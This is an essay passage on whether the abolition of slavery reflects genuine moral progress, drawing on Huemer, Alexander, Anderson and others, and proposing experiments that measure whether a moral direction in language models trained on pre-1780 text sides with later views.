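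Scott Alexander's *Don't Be An Asch-Hole*, named after a psychologist who studied conformity, asks whether a change of mind like this reflects insight. He imagines bringing a white Southerner from the early 1800s to the present. The visitor might learn few new facts, but Alexander can't imagine him defending slavery for long. He then asks whether the visitor would keep his new opinion after going home. If he had only conformed to the people around him, he would go back to his old one.

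The researcher can train a model further on Southern defences of slavery from the 1830s and 1840s, then fit the direction again to the same uncontested acts. If the score for slavery depends on what the text approves of, *L* should fall towards 0. If it depends on harm, *L* should fall less, except where the new text teaches the model false claims, such as that slaves were happy. Training one copy of the model on the factual claims and another on the praise would help show which of the two caused a fall in *L*.

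### Whether abolition had to happen

Huemer's argument depends on the trend towards liberal values being fairly robust. If abolition was an accident, so was part of the trend. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown defends the view that abolition was not inevitable. He and the interviewer consider whether a modest change to the world of 1600 could have left slavery widespread today.

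Abolition might have gone differently without the American Revolution, because slaveholders in Virginia and Jamaica would have remained in one empire, with a larger joint interest in stopping Parliament from abolishing slavery. William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that abolition may have depended on a particular campaign. Like Britain, the Netherlands was rich and commercial, but it had no comparable mass antislavery movement, and slavery in its colony of Suriname lasted until 1863.

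Sauer's *Moral Teleology* takes the opposite side without relying on moral facts. It argues that certain mechanisms, combined with the right institutions, consistently push societies towards moral improvement. It is hard to decide between these views from the historical record, because abolition happened once and spread from country to country.

If moral opinion could easily have developed differently, that weakens the argument from history more than it weakens the hopeful reading of the direction. Suppose slavery could easily have survived, and the later view could have been that slavery is fine. Slavery's score on a direction in a model trained on text up to 1780 would be the same in either case, because the training text would be the same. If the direction sided against slavery, that would reflect what the old text contains, regardless of which opinion later won.

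It would also leave open what made people act on that content. Rehren and Blunden, in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (2024), argue that we have no idea whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. Hermann's *The dynamics of moral progress*, which responds to Moody-Adams, attributes moral progress mainly to changing social and economic conditions and to what people could know.

Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher who studied the American debate over slavery, doubts that reflection did much to correct slaveholders' moral bias. White abolitionists appealed to the Golden Rule and to human equality before God. Their opponents accepted both principles but denied that either ruled out slavery. Asking owners to imagine themselves as slaves failed for similar reasons. Making one's principles and judgments fit together didn't clearly favour abolition either, because many abolitionists shared their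 opponents' premises about authority, scripture and race. Anderson thinks contention by the oppressed did more, by which she means enslaved and free black people challenging slavery themselves, for example by escaping, testifying and organising.

Her evidence comes mainly from one country, and some groups have gained protection without being able to contend for it, as cattle did when Parliament passed a law against cruelty to them in 1822. Still, her account gives a reason to expect a low *L* before 1780, when little of this contention had reached print. One exception was the case of James Somerset, who escaped from his owner in London and won his freedom in court in 1772. The researcher could remove reports of escapes, revolts and lawsuits from the training text, keep the arguments of white reformers, and see which *L* depends on more.

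If *L* stayed high without those reports, Anderson could still be right about people. Slaveholders may have had everything they needed to recognize that slavery was wrong but ignored it for profit, a motive the model lacks. The result would then suggest that bias kept the owners from recognizing the wrong, and reflection alone may not remove that bias.

### Treating today's view as the right answer

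Calling the later view correct because it is ours would be circular. Huemer calls this problem "bootstrapping" when he explains why cultural influence seems to undermine moral beliefs. People who got their moral beliefs from their culture can't use those beliefs to show that their culture is unusually good at finding moral truth. A researcher would make the same mistake by treating agreement with present opinion as proof that the direction represents goodness, and then citing the direction as support for present opinion.

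Wilson acknowledges that the people who accepted slavery included thoughtful philosophers with much the same emotions as ours, and that they had justifications for it. She also grants that moral opinion keeps changing in ways nobody foresees. She still concludes that slavery in the ancient world must have been wrong, because otherwise humanity would have learned nothing about slavery since, which she thinks is plainly false. I find her conclusion hard to doubt, but someone who did doubt it would also reject her premise that we have learned something.

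*A Pluralistic, Dynamic Conception of Moral Progress* makes the same objection to measuring progress by the moral facts. People today would have to know all of those facts, which is implausible given how often their predecessors were wrong. The paper also warns that dropping an old norm can look better than it is. For example, in an unjust society that gives poor unmarried mothers no support, a norm against having children outside marriage might be better than no such norm.

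Researchers can test whether the direction sides with the later view without deciding which view is right. Concluding that it sides with the better view requires the moral assumption that the later view is better. Nearly everyone will grant that assumption for slavery, but many won't for premarital sex or euthanasia, so researchers should report those scores without calling either view correct.

How people reached a view can give some support for calling it "better". By 1900 far more formerly enslaved people had published their own accounts than by 1780, and far more readers had seen them. An opinion formed after hearing from the people affected has an advantage, whatever the opinion is. This argument is still circular, because the belief that everyone affected deserves a hearing is itself a liberal value. But many defenders of slavery accepted that value for disputes among themselves.

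The same caution applies to using such a direction on present-day questions. If directions in old models reliably sided with later views, a present-day direction that scored a common, widely approved practice as bad would deserve attention. Alexander applies his thought experiment to eating meat and finds that he would have little to say to a society that had given it up. A low score for factory farming might reflect the same latent objection, or it might come from the many vegetarians who write on the web, and we have no text from the future to check it against.
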